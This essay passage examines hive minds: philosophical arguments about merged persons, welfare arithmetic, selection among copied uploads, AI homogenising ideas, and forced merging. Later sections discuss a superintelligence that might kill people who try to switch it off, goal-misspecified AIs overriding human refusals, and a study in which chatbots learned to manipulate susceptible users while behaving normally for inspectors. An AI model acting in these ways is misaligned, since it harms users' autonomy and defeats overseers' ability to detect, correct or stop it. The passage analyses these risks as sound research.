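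Danaher and Petersen also suggest that joining a collective might be a practical way to live much longer, possibly forever. But the collective, like Bernal's compound brain, could live on without preserving the people who had joined it.

Each of these benefits would have to be large enough to make up for what the members lose. Danaher and Petersen reasonably say that every way of life involves trade-offs, and that a devoted parent may have to give up some success at work. But the parent still exists to enjoy the children, while an individual who joins an extreme hive mind may no longer exist to enjoy the intimacy, meaning and long life it offers.

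### Christie's mergers and collectives

In an essay on the Borg for the emerging-technology think tank IEET, Danaher distinguished humanism from individualism. He used "humanism" to mean basing values on what is special about human beings, and "individualism" to mean treating each distinct self as a source of value and a bearer of rights. A man with two robotic arms connected to his nerves is partly a machine but still one individual, and a chimpanzee could have rights as an individual without being human. Danaher concluded that the Borg are threatening because they destroy individuals, not because they mix flesh and machinery.

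The philosopher Tim Christie argued in 2009 that human morality depends on people being separate. He was replying to Parfit, who thought the boundaries between persons were a shallow fact, more like borders between countries than like rivers or mountains. Christie answered that a shallow fact can still matter a great deal. Each human being has a particular history, is a single organism and can plan for its own future, and moral rules have to suit creatures like that.

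To show how much depends on people being separate, Christie imagined creatures who are not. Philosophical Disquisitions quotes both of his examples. In one, "mergers" are exactly like humans, except that when two unattached ones meet, they cannot help shaking hands, and their hands fuse. They stay joined for three or four years, then split and start again with somebody else. If someone tickles the shared hand, both laugh, and if someone cuts it, both feel pain. Each keeps their own desires and can try to walk away, but the other can refuse to move.

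Ordinary rules about consent and bodily privacy would be hard to apply to such a pair. If one of them promised to help a friend move house, he would need the other's agreement. A court could not imprison a thief without also imprisoning the innocent person attached to him. Danaher agreed that mergers would need different rules, but pointed out that conjoined twins already raise some of the same problems, and people have managed to deal with them.

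Christie's other example is a species whose members have human bodies but share one mind. When one of them remembers something, they all do, and when one wins the lottery, they are all elated. It would make little sense to blame one body for what it did, because the shared mind made the decision. Christie thought the moral differences between this species and ours would be "so substantial that it is hard to imagine" them.

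If he is right, his argument also undermines the case for hive minds, since Danaher and Petersen judge them by human values such as intimacy and achievement. They reply that people could become a hive mind gradually, with their existing values justifying each step. But the earlier steps would change the people judging the later ones, who might then approve of a result they would have rejected at the start.

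Christie's claim seems too strong in one respect, because people could know at least some of what would make such a life better or worse. We may be unable to say whether promises or privacy would have any use in a collective, but any pain it involved would still be bad for whoever felt it.

### Could people stop being individuals?

Christie's point about organisms also supports a more practical objection, that people cannot avoid being individuals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives the best reason for this, which is that a body can do only one thing at a time. If a woman wants to stay in bed and also wants to keep her job, she has to settle the conflict because she has only one body. She therefore has to act as a single agent, even if Parfit is right that there is no deep fact about who she is.

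Danaher and Petersen give four replies. One is that people already resemble bees or ants, because they build things that none of them fully understands. No one person fully understands a jet engine, but its designers still have separate bodies. Another reply is that some people don't feel like lasting individuals. The philosopher Galen Strawson, for example, describes himself as a series of short-lived selves that share a body. But his description concerns the connection between one person's past and future. He doesn't describe any trouble telling himself apart from other people, and he still has to make his own decisions.

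Another reply is that the obstacle to living without individuals is technological. Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments would not apply if people could merge bodies or otherwise overcome the need for each body to act as a unit. This reply succeeds, but it shows only that such a life might become possible.

Finally, Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hive mind could count as a very large individual, in which case the values people associate with individuals would apply to it. It could be free, for instance, and have its own plans. This is coherent, and it might comfort someone who worried that freedom would vanish from the universe, but not someone who worried about losing her own. The suggestion also fits badly with the argument from impartiality, because a very large individual could be just as attached to itself as a small one.

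### Communism and consent

Critics of hive minds can point to communist and nationalist regimes, which put the group above the individual and killed millions. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes were not trying to merge anyone's mind. Communists wanted to end capitalism and make people freer and more equal, while nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks these regimes were failed attempts at a hive mind.

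They also suggest that past attempts may have gone badly because the technology to make people ignore their own needs did not exist. I find this much less reassuring. Those regimes caused suffering by forcing people to serve ends they did not share, and by leaving nobody with the power to stop it. Technology that made people ignore their own needs would stop the victims from complaining, and might also remove the last obstacle to such a regime.

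Danaher and Petersen argue that nobody should be forced to join a hive mind. One objection is that consent is a rule for individuals, so a society that fully embraced hive minds would have no use for it. They reply that people are individuals now, so the rules for joining should suit individuals. That seems right for people deciding whether to join. For people who are already partly merged, they say that consent could still matter, "even if only for legacy reasons", which is a weak reason to give a member who is having second thoughts.

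The other objection compares joining a hive mind to selling oneself into slavery, which many people think nobody can validly consent to. Danaher and Petersen say that slavery is terrible partly because slaves keep their sense of individuality but lose their freedom. If members of a hive mind keep enough individuality, they should be free to leave. If they lose it completely, joining is more like euthanasia or suicide, and people who accept that someone can rationally choose to die should accept that someone can rationally choose to join. They add that, unlike in suicide, some parts of the person would live on in the collective.

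This answer leaves out the worst case. A member might keep her own experiences and her sense of who she is while the collective controlled what she did and would not let her leave. *When two become one* warns about this kind of psychological domination, which matches its description of slavery quite closely. A principle that members should be free to leave would not ensure that she could.

The comparison with euthanasia also offers little support for a healthy thirty-year-old who wants to join a merged mind, because people who accept euthanasia mostly have in mind patients who are suffering badly. Danaher and Petersen sensibly recommend trying moderate forms of merging before doing anything irreversible. A trial would help people choose between moderate forms, but no reversible trial could show what it is like to lose one's individual identity permanently.

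### How many people are there to count?

Suppose a thousand people each have a welfare of 10, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living. They then merge into a single mind with a welfare of 50. Average welfare rises from 10 to 50, but total welfare falls from 10,000 to 50. Any welfare above 10 would have raised the average, but the merged mind would need a welfare of 10,000 to match the old total.

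These figures assume that the members no longer count separately. If they do still count, the results look very different.

| What exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand separate people at 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| One mind at 11, with no members who count | 11 | 11 |
| One mind at 10,000, with no members who count | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A thousand linked members at 11, with no further mind | 11,000 | 11 |
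| A thousand linked members at 8, plus a collective mind at 2,000 | 10,000 | 9.99 |

If the members still count as separate individuals and are slightly happier than before, the merger is an improvement in both total and average happiness, even if the merged mind is not ecstatic. If they no longer count separately, someone who cares about total happiness should regard the merger as a disaster unless the merged mind is extraordinarily happy. So people could agree about everything the merged mind feels and still disagree about whether the merger was a catastrophe.

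In the last row, the members are worse off and the collective's welfare makes up the difference. Adding its welfare to theirs is legitimate only if the collective has experiences of its own. If its happiness consists of theirs, the sum counts the same happiness twice. Combined minds, which in Sebo's sense share the very same states, raise a similar problem. If a thousand members share one pleasure worth 10, it could count once, for a total of 10, or once for each member, for a total of 10,000. Which total is right depends on whether we should count pleasures or the people who have them.

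Total and average welfare are both uncomfortable guides here. If average welfare is what matters, replacing eight billion contented people with one slightly more contented mind would be an improvement, which is very hard to believe. If the total matters instead, that mind would need eight billion times the welfare of an ordinary person to match the people it replaced, and it is hard to say what that would be like. With eight billion brains, it might have far more capacity for joy than a human being, but nobody knows whether welfare grows with the amount of brain.

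A longer life would raise the merged mind's total welfare. Suppose the thousand people each had fifty years left, with a welfare of 10 per year. Together they could expect a total of 500,000. A merged mind with a welfare of 20 per year would have to live 25,000 years to match that.

Many philosophers would object to adding up welfare in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, many people accept maximising welfare within a single life but reject it across different lives, because it ignores the separateness of persons. A woman may put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, since she both suffers and benefits. On this view, that reasoning would not justify making her suffer for an hour to spare a stranger. After a complete merger, the collective would be one person, so this objection would no longer apply inside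 it, even if it sacrificed one of its bodies to benefit the rest.

But people are still separate when they decide whether to merge. Suppose that half of the thousand have a welfare of 18 and the other half, who are ill, have a welfare of 2. Their average is 10, and they merge into a mind with a welfare of 11. If they all survive as that mind, 500 people gain 9 and 500 lose 7. If none of them survives, all thousand lose whatever good life they had left, and only the new mind, which did not exist when they chose, benefits. The average rises by the same amount in both cases, so the rise is a poor reason for any particular person to agree.

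### A contented collective

The television series *Pluribus*, which began in November 2025, is a better test of these intuitions than *Star Trek*. A virus made from a code in a signal from space joins nearly everyone on Earth into one mind. The few people who are immune include Carol, a bad-tempered novelist. The collective is kind to her, answers her questions, says it is happy and wants her to join. Viewers who are horrified can't be reacting to cruelty or ugliness, as they might be with the Borg.

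They might still be reacting to how it happened, since nobody agreed to catch the virus and a great many people died as it spread. To judge the merged life on its own, we have to imagine that everyone volunteered and nobody died. Much of the horror would then go, but some would probably remain, because Carol could travel the world and keep meeting the same person.

In an online dialogue based on the series, Carol asks Zosia, the woman through whom the collective usually speaks to her, whether the collective is one happy person or many. Zosia says that it feels like many pieces of one mind with a single will. She compares her own body to a pair of legs that keep walking while their owner thinks about where to go. Carol is appalled because she gives no moral weight to the parts of her own brain, so it seems to her that eight billion people have been replaced by one.

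Zosia replies that Carol ignores the parts of her brain because they are primitive, not because they lack a will of their own. If Carol had a complete human being in her head instead of a visual cortex, and his only wish was to process what she saw, she would surely think he mattered. Zosia says each member of the collective is still as complex as any human being, so each one's happiness counts.

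This is a good argument that someone can matter without having an independent will. But the man in Carol's head matters because he has experiences of his own, and Zosia has not shown that the members do. Each member's brain, though complex, may be doing only part of the thinking of one larger mind. Carol herself notices that the members all seem to have the same personality and that their actions appear to come from a single train of thought, as if they were copies of one program. She wonders whether to call them instances instead of individuals.

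If Carol is right, the members have lost their individuality, but they may still be separate from one another. There could be eight billion people with the same cheerful character, each having their own sensations, and so eight billion happy lives with very little variety. Or there could be one mind that sees through everyone's eyes. Zosia can't settle this by answering honestly, because the collective might sincerely say it was happy in either case.

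## Could people be led into merging without being forced?

People could end up in merged minds without anyone forcing them if merged minds earned more and multiplied faster than separate ones. Several writers have made this argument about uploads. Anyone with a suitable computer could copy an upload, but computers cost money, so the uploads whose work earned the most would have the most copies. Uploads that merged, or that readily sacrificed themselves for a group, might earn more than uploads that guarded their separate identities. In that case, because a copy starts with its original's attitudes, minds that did not care about keeping their identity would spread until they made up nearly the whole population.

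Merging could spread without any upload changing its mind about it, because uploads that hate the idea will have fewer copies than rivals that accept it.

Earnings affect human evolution much less than they would affect the evolution of uploads. Sotala and Valpola point out that a top lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three, and that children often don't share their parents' preferences. An upload could spend its wages on copying itself, or sell an employer the right to copy it, and a copy of an adult wouldn't need raising.

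### What kind of mind would win?

The versions of the argument differ mainly over what the successful minds give up. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined uploads handing over parts of themselves to specialised modules. An upload might hire one module to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to manage its personal life. Uploads that insisted on doing all this themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient uploads would gradually displace them. Bostrom thought this could end in a rich and complicated society that contained nobody whose welfare mattered. His uploads break into parts instead of merging, much as minds do in Moravec's *Mind Children*.

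Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list, expected uploads that gave up the boundaries between their minds to outcompete those that stayed separate. He used the example of an airliner's crew. When flight control gives the captain a new altitude, the other pilots overhear it and start adjusting the controls before the captain has finished talking. If the captain can't make out the message, he can ask the co-pilot. Sotala inferred that the most competitive societies would be those that processed information fastest. Uploads could connect their brains directly, and at high enough bandwidth they would lose some of their individuality.

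The cockpit example only partly supports this. The co-pilot can help because she heard the message for herself, whereas a single mind that misheard it would have nobody to ask. Sotala also thought that copies of one person would join most easily, since they are nearly identical and can trust each other as they trust themselves. But copies know mostly the same things, so they have less to gain from sharing. An economist would learn far more from a physicist than from her own copy, but she has less reason to trust the physicist.

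*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes successful minds that give up their lives but never merge. Shulman calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, but a company could save an upload at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start a fresh one. If the upload does twice as much in its best hour as in an average hour, the company gets twice the work from the same computers. Shulman thought the gain might be severalfold for short tasks.

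A superorganism could also teach a skill to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned it best and delete the rest. Regular deletion would also keep the group loyal, because a copy that lasts a day has little time to develop its own aims. Uploads that cared about their own survival would try to escape.

Shulman doesn't think willing uploads would be hard to find. Some people already agree with Parfit that psychological connections matter more than identity. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even an upload that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them care about one another. If it is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, things will probably go better by its standards if the copies look after each other.

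Shulman's argument could hold even if nobody merged. In Danaher and Petersen's terms, a superorganism has high rational unity but no phenomenal unity, because each copy has its own experiences. The copies remain separate, but they have the same character and almost no interest in their own survival.

Sotala and Valpola present merging as a solution to the problem of trust. Members of a group are often tempted to let the others do the work, and allies can betray each other, which two merged minds can't do. A mind that wanted to protect Finland's economy might therefore merge with one that wanted to protect Sweden's, and the resulting mind would pursue both aims. They compare such minds to bacteria, which swap useful genes without regard for their genetic identity, and suggest that merged minds might treat memories the same way. They call uploads that would accept this "coalescence-ready",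 and think that a large part of humanity might end up indifferent to personal identity.

The argument also implies that, other things being equal, a merged mind that wants only to make more copies of itself will beat one that also wants to protect a particular landmark. People who merged to promote a cause they loved could therefore lose out to minds with no such cause, just as separate people had lost out to them.

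### How fast could they take over?

Suppose that minds willing to merge start as 1% of uploads, or one for every 99 others. To make up 99% of uploads, they must reach 99 for every one other, so their ratio to the others must grow 99 × 99 = 9,801-fold.

If willing minds make 1% more copies than the others in each round of copying, their odds grow by a factor of 1.01 per round. With an advantage of *s*, the odds grow by a factor of (1 + *s*)ⁿ over *n* rounds. Growing by a factor of 9,801 therefore takes *n* = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + *s*) rounds, which is about 924 for a 1% advantage and about 96 for a 10% advantage. How long this takes depends on the length of a round.

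| Advantage per round | Rounds needed | One round every 25 years | One round a month | One round a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 230,000 years | 766 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 924 | 23,100 years | 77 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 96 | 2,400 years | 8 years | 3 months |

Even a 10% advantage would take more than 2,000 years at the pace of human generations. But a round a month is not an absurd assumption for uploads. The economist Robin Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* (2016) that an economy run by uploads might double every few weeks.

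Even if nearly everybody disliked merging at first, that would do little to stop it from spreading. If only one upload in a million were willing to merge, a 10% advantage would bring the willing to 99% of uploads in about 193 rounds, roughly twice as many rounds as if they had started at 1%.

Sotala and Valpola imagine an even faster process. If the best worker in a profession were 0.1% better than the second best and did not mind being copied any number of times, every employer might copy only him. In such a market, one round might be enough. But if the best separate mind were 0.1% better than the best merged one, perhaps because merging was slightly distracting, every employer would copy the separate mind instead.

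### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes the advantage is what remains after subtracting all the drawbacks of merging. If merging made minds 10% more productive but coordinating them took up 12% of their computing time, merged minds would produce about 3% less than separate minds (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968) and would become rarer.

It also assumes that the advantage stays the same however common the willing minds become. But the first group to combine economics with physics might find many connections that others had missed, leaving hardly any for the thousandth group to find. If a 10% advantage shrank as willing minds spread, and disappeared when they made up half the population, their share would never exceed half.

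The share of people who refuse to merge can fall without hurting anyone. Suppose 990,000 of a million uploads refuse. If they all live on without making copies while the willing minds multiply to 98 million, the refusers fall from 99% of the population to 1%.

Shulman gives a reason to expect something worse. Uploads would keep copying themselves until wages barely covered the rent on a computer. A slightly more productive group could then outbid the others for computers, and an upload that lived on its wages could no longer afford to run. An upload with savings could still refuse to merge, but one without savings might not be able to keep running if it refused, even though nobody was forcing it to merge.

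The weakest assumption is that uploads would have jobs at all. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when uploading arrives, which leaves a long period of high demand for uploads. The takeoff forecasts instead have AI replacing human researchers while uploading is still far off. If AI could do the work more cheaply than uploads, the workers who earned the most would still be copied the most, but they would be AI systems that were never human. A world full of merged human minds would then be less likely, but only because human minds, merged or not, would compete poorly with AI.

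### Why separate minds might persist

In *We, Borg*, Sandberg notes that multicellular bodies and insect colonies have evolved successfully, yet single-celled organisms and solitary animals are still the norm. He suggests that hive minds might similarly fail to displace every other way of life, especially since outsiders could survive by exploiting them.

This is good evidence that collectives don't always win, but bacteria thrive partly because they can live in places and on foods that an elephant can't use. Uploads would all need computer time and would have to rent it from the same owners. Separate minds would be safest if they were better suited than merged ones to some kinds of work, such as work that depended on an independent opinion.

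In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson argued that Shulman had overlooked many of the disadvantages of close coordination. Copies of an upload that do different jobs will adapt to them, and it may be hard to combine everything they have learned in one mind. If a company uses only short-lived copies of a single upload, that upload has to be fairly good at everything, and it will probably be worse at accounting than a copy that has done nothing else for ten years.

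Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could give minds most of the benefits of cooperation without shared values. For example, an upload could agree before being copied that the copy would run only as long as it could pay for itself. Because shared values are common within a single body or firm but much less common across a species or nation, Hanson inferred that they become harder to maintain as groups grow. He accepted that uploads might form rather larger loyal groups than people do, but saw no reason to expect one as large as a civilisation.

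Much of this disagreement depends on how well anyone will understand the brain. Hanson's objection about specialised copies would be much weaker if exocortices could pool what different minds had learned. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that brains will still be so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an upload beyond a few tweaks. His uploads therefore stay separate partly because of this assumption, and superhuman researchers in a takeoff might well learn enough about the brain to make it false.

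Hanson expects uploads to remain separate minds, but his picture is less reassuring about their individuality. He expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Most uploads would be temporary copies that ended after a short task. The other copies would see this not as death but as a part of their lives they had chosen not to remember. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he predicted that uploads would base their identity less on their own personality and more on belonging to a particular team. According to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, one of his bigger conclusions is that upload society would be more conformist and communal than today's. Hanson rejects Shulman's giant superorganisms but agrees that selection would favour minds that can calmly accept the end of a copy.

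### Could limits on copying stop it?

If governments limited copying, willing minds could not spread this way, though they could still try to persuade others to join them. Shulman doubted that one country could limit copying alone, because a country that allowed self-sacrificing uploads might grow so much faster that its neighbours would have to drop their own limits or accept its power. He thought only some form of global governance strong enough to control the competition could prevent this. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could limit copying, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

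Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict merging if minds willing to merge did so well in the labour market that everyone else felt pressure to follow. They are unsure that such laws would work if merging had large benefits and was hard to police.

Even partial success might be valuable. If a tax on merged minds cut their advantage from 10% to 1%, they would take 924 rounds instead of 96 to reach 99%. At one round a month, that is 77 years instead of eight, which would give people much longer to find out what merging did to those who tried it.

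### Could a person and an AI become one individual?

Selection could also act on people who never upload. Evolution has turned independent organisms into parts of larger ones several times. Complex cells arose when one microbe came to live inside another, and the inner one's descendants, the mitochondria, can no longer live on their own. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether people's growing dependence on AI could have a similar result. They note that AI already shapes what people see, choose, believe and do. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the article, says that humans and AI could come to function as one individual "subject to selection at the collective level".

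Merging would require more than dependence. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) suggests a simple way for this to happen, in which parents' devices copy their algorithms to their children's devices. If one family's AI gave especially good advice about health and money, each child got a copy, and families with better systems raised more children, then selection would act on the family and its AI together.

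Present AI systems are not much like this, because companies replace them often and give millions of customers the same one, so children would inherit little that differs between families. Selection that depended on human births would also be slow. With a new generation every 25 years, a 10% advantage would take about 2,400 years to have the effect the table describes. A takeoff would not change that unless people and their AI systems began to reproduce faster.

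It is also unclear whether such a change would merge anybody's mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human-AI combination that had become an evolutionary individual would need to be a cognitive individual too. For example, a person and their mitochondria reproduce together, and natural selection acts on them as a unit, but nobody thinks the mitochondria share the person's thoughts. Similarly, the members of a family with an inherited AI could still have private experiences and disagree about everything.

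The more immediate danger is to people's freedom to decide things for themselves. A press release on the science news service idw says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy. It adds that the outcome for humans and AI will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship.

### Drifting towards a hive mind

People might merge even if it gave them no competitive advantage, as long as it was convenient enough. Danaher and Petersen think people are already drifting towards hive minds, and they find it hard to imagine anyone resisting a link between brains once it was easy to use. They say that whether people should give in to the temptation is a separate question.

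In *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind*, Sirois makes a similar prediction but is more worried about it. He thinks people online are beginning to behave like neurons in a larger brain, repeating much more information than they create. He compares social media mobs to a hive that does not tolerate dissent. He thinks people who wanted to remain individuals would eventually have to disconnect entirely, and that they are very unlikely to do so.

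Neither article includes data on whether people are becoming more closely joined, and some everyday behaviour suggests they are not. Almost anyone with a phone can make a video call, yet many people prefer to text, which conveys far less and lets them choose when to answer. They want to stay in touch while controlling how much of themselves they share. A brain link might therefore be popular for sending messages but not for sharing every passing mood.

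Drifting in small steps is dangerous mainly when people can't go back. Someone who relies on satellite navigation for years may forget how to read a map. Someone whose colleagues all answer messages within a minute may lose her job if she answers only once a day. A brain link could have both effects, because its users might lose the habit of explaining themselves in words, and their employers might come to expect instant access to what they knew. People who adopted the link for convenience would then face the kind of pressure that worried Sotala and Valpola, though nobody had planned it.

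### Is AI making people think alike?

People could also lose individuality without any link between their brains, by relying on the same AI systems for ideas and words. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT users' ideas were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. About 94% of the ideas from the ChatGPT group overlapped with other people's, while none of the ideas from the group without ChatGPT did. Nine participants in the ChatGPT group independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

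A shared AI can also make one group's writing more like another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics connected with their own culture, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style.

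Switching to another company's AI may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most of the 1,250 answers said either that time is a river or that time is a weaver. If many models give similar answers, a person who consults three of them may think she has heard three opinions when she has heard only one.

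But the effect depends on how people use AI. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people from over forty countries example ideas before asking for their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, though not individually more creative. These participants had to think of something themselves, whereas the toy designers could hand in ChatGPT's answers. AI may be better for individuality when people use it as one influence among several than when they let it write the answer.

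These experiments measure what people produced in a short session, often for a task they had little reason to care about. A person who lets ChatGPT name an imaginary toy may still have strong views about religion and raise her children in her own way. It would be more worrying if people who used AI for years developed more similar values and kept thinking alike when not using it.

Even that would leave them just as separate. Each of the nine people who invented the same castle did so privately, knowing nothing about the others, and researchers noticed the coincidence only by comparing their answers.

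If Sotala is right that similar minds are the easiest to join, years of relying on the same AI might make people easier to merge later. It would also give them less reason to merge, because people who already have the same ideas have little to learn from sharing a mind.

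## Could people be merged or altered by force, and what would prevent it?

Unlike competition and convenience, which let people refuse if they are willing to give up a lot, force leaves them no choice. But force takes effort, so anyone who used it would presumably expect to gain something.

Sandberg expected unwilling members to be more trouble than they were worth, because a collective that absorbed people by force would then have to think with them. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that 1,024 members each do one unit of work, and that a captive would add one more. If her distress distracts every member by a tenth of one percent, the collective loses 1.024 units, which is more than she adds. In a collective of a million, a distraction of about one part in a million per member would cancel her contribution. Her captors could limit the damage by connecting her to fewer minds. In Sandberg's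 hypercube she would have ten direct neighbours, and if her distress went no further, each of them could lose almost a tenth of its work before the collective was worse off for including her.

Sandberg's exception is a collective that has no use for its recruits' own skills and ideas. It could have them "mentally reformatted" into standard drones. That would end the disturbance, but it would also erase most of what made a particular person worth capturing, leaving a healthy brain and body that the collective could get in other ways. Sandberg thought that people who grew up connected to the collective would fit in far better, as would copies of members who already suited it. So reformatting captives makes sense only where it is easier than raising or copying new members. That might be the case among biological people, because a child takes nearly twenty years to grow up and a captive is already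 grown, but probably never among uploads, which can be copied so quickly.

A more skilful collective could keep a captive's knowledge and remove only her objections. Sotala and Valpola suggest that memories and skills might one day pass between minds without the desires attached to them, and they worry about enemies who could extract everything a mind knows. Sandberg's argument therefore applies mainly to collectives that lack this skill. It also doesn't apply to a collective that recruits out of conviction, like Stapledon's missionaries, who might accept a loss to save their neighbours from ignorance.

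### Would an indifferent superintelligence bother?

A superintelligence whose goal had nothing to do with people would have even less use for their minds. Merging with a human mind would slow it down, and if it needed something a person knew, it could ask her or scan her brain once.

A system that could use everyone's brains for computing could more easily build chip factories. Early in a takeoff, if chips were scarce, brains might look like a large supply of low-power computing, since each needs about 20 watts and all eight billion need about 160 gigawatts. But using them would mean operating on billions of people, putting perhaps millions of connections into each head, and waiting months or years for each brain to adapt.

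Such a system might harm people for other reasons. People take up land and energy, and they might try to switch it off or build a rival. At first it might need human workers to run mines and power stations, so it would have a reason to keep them cooperative through payment, threats or implants, but only until robots could do the work. People therefore have more cause to fear that an indifferent superintelligence would kill them than that it would absorb them. It might also ignore them, but only while they were not in its way and held nothing it could use.

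An AI with a goal that mentions people might still produce an outcome that leaves them out. Yudkowsky warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

### Overriding people for their own good

The risk of forced merging is greater if the superintelligence's goal concerns living people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out interfering with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. An AI whose goal is to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

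Merging could satisfy a goal in the same unwelcome way. A superintelligence told to abolish war and inequality might join everyone into a single mind, leaving no separate people to fight or be unequal. It might understand that its programmers had not meant this, but that would not stop it unless its goal was to do what they meant.

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows how such a power might deal with objectors. His robots exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and to prevent harm they forbid people to drive, cook or play dangerous sports. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the machine that controls them and fails. The robots treat his objection as a medical problem and operate on his brain, and he wakes up delighted with them. Another man, Underhill, sees what has happened and hastily insists that he is happy too. Sledge is still a separate person after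 the operation, but he has lost the judgement that made him object.

In Yudkowsky's novella "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), aliens called the Superhappies want to change humanity because they cannot bear the suffering of human children, not because they are following faulty instructions. They share thoughts as directly as they share genes. They propose to remove pain, embarrassment and heartbreak from human nature, and offer to take on some human values in return. Many of the humans want to use force to stop another species they have just met from eating its own conscious children, so they can hardly reply that nobody may ever interfere with another species' way of life. In one ending the Superhappies make these changes. In the other, humans blow up a star to cut off the route to human worlds, killing billions of their own people.

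A better definition of harm might have fixed Williamson's robots, but it would not help with the Superhappies, who know what people want and overrule them because they think people are wrong to want it. A benevolent superintelligence would be safe only if it treated a refusal as a reason to stop, even when it was sure the refusal was a mistake.

### AI that gains by changing what people want

Some AI systems already have an incentive to change the people they serve, although no chatbot can operate on Sledge's brain. Engineers often train AI on users' reactions, and a system can improve those reactions by serving people better or by making them easier to please.

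Suppose a future AI looks after Ruth, who wants to stay separate from other minds, and it can change her wishes. The table shows scores out of ten for two outcomes.

| Whose wishes count | Leave Ruth separate | Make her want to merge, then merge her |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is now | 6 | 0 |
| Ruth as she would be afterwards | 6 | 10 |

An AI that followed Ruth's later wishes would change her mind and then merge her. An AI that followed only her present wishes would leave her separate, but it would also have a reason to keep her away from books and friends that might change her mind in ordinary ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should do when people's preferences can change. Each one either allows influence that people would not want or makes the system too cautious.

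*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) suggests that AI systems can learn to act on this incentive. In its experiment, chatbots trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate those who were open to it. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to pick them out and behaved normally with nearly everyone else.

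The users were not real people, and winning approval in a conversation is far from rewriting someone's values. The selectiveness is still worrying because an inspector looking at the average conversation could easily miss it. A system that could also write to people's brains would have the same incentive and a much more powerful way to act on it.

### What would a government gain?

Sotala and Valpola ask whether merging minds would be useful in espionage or on the battlefield, and whether it could lead to arms races. They also warn that an enemy could build a deliberately flawed mind, with false information or hidden aims, and send it to merge with the other side. A careful army would therefore hesitate to merge with prisoners, though it might still want to read their minds. In *Cyborg Mind*, MacKellar (2019) warns that connecting a brain to a powerful system might give outside powers "direct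 and abusive access to the inner being of a person".

A government could stay in power by altering people's values, without merging their minds. It might not need to alter many people, because a dictator depends most on the police and the army. Some dictators have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot, and a government could remove that danger by making its soldiers unable to want to refuse.

A takeoff would change these incentives in two opposite ways. A government whose economy ran on AI would lose less if a crude procedure damaged its citizens' abilities, so it would have less reason to be careful. But if AI also did the policing and fighting, the government would need people's loyalty less. The temptation might be greatest when a government could already alter minds but still depended on people to carry out its orders.

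### Would forced merging be murder?

Sotala and Valpola ask this question without answering it. If Albert stops existing when he becomes part of Albob, whoever forced him to merge has killed him. If he survives to some degree, or surgeons can separate him again, the crime is more like kidnapping.

*When two become one* suggests that the speed of a merger could matter. A rapid merger might break so many of the direct links between a person's earlier and later mind that the old psychological identity dies, while a gradual one might preserve it. This is a reasonable view of survival, but it would be an odd rule for courts, because an attacker who absorbed his victim over ten years would be guilty of a lesser crime than one who did it in a day. Legislators could avoid this problem by making forced merging a crime in itself, with a penalty that did not depend on any theory of personal identity.

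Even if forced merging were a crime, punishing it would be awkward. If Albert forced Bob to merge with him, a court could imprison only the merged mind, which would be as much Bob's as Albert's. That mind might also testify that it was glad the merger had happened.

*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) suggests that responsibility could depend on whether a merger is reversible. If a merged mind can't be separated, we must treat it as one individual. If separate people can re-emerge, we may hold them individually accountable as members of a group. This is sensible for people who merged willingly and then did something wrong together. But if the merger was forced, this rule would reward the attacker for making it permanent, because the victim would no longer count as a separate person with a complaint against the attacker.

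### Whose consent is it?

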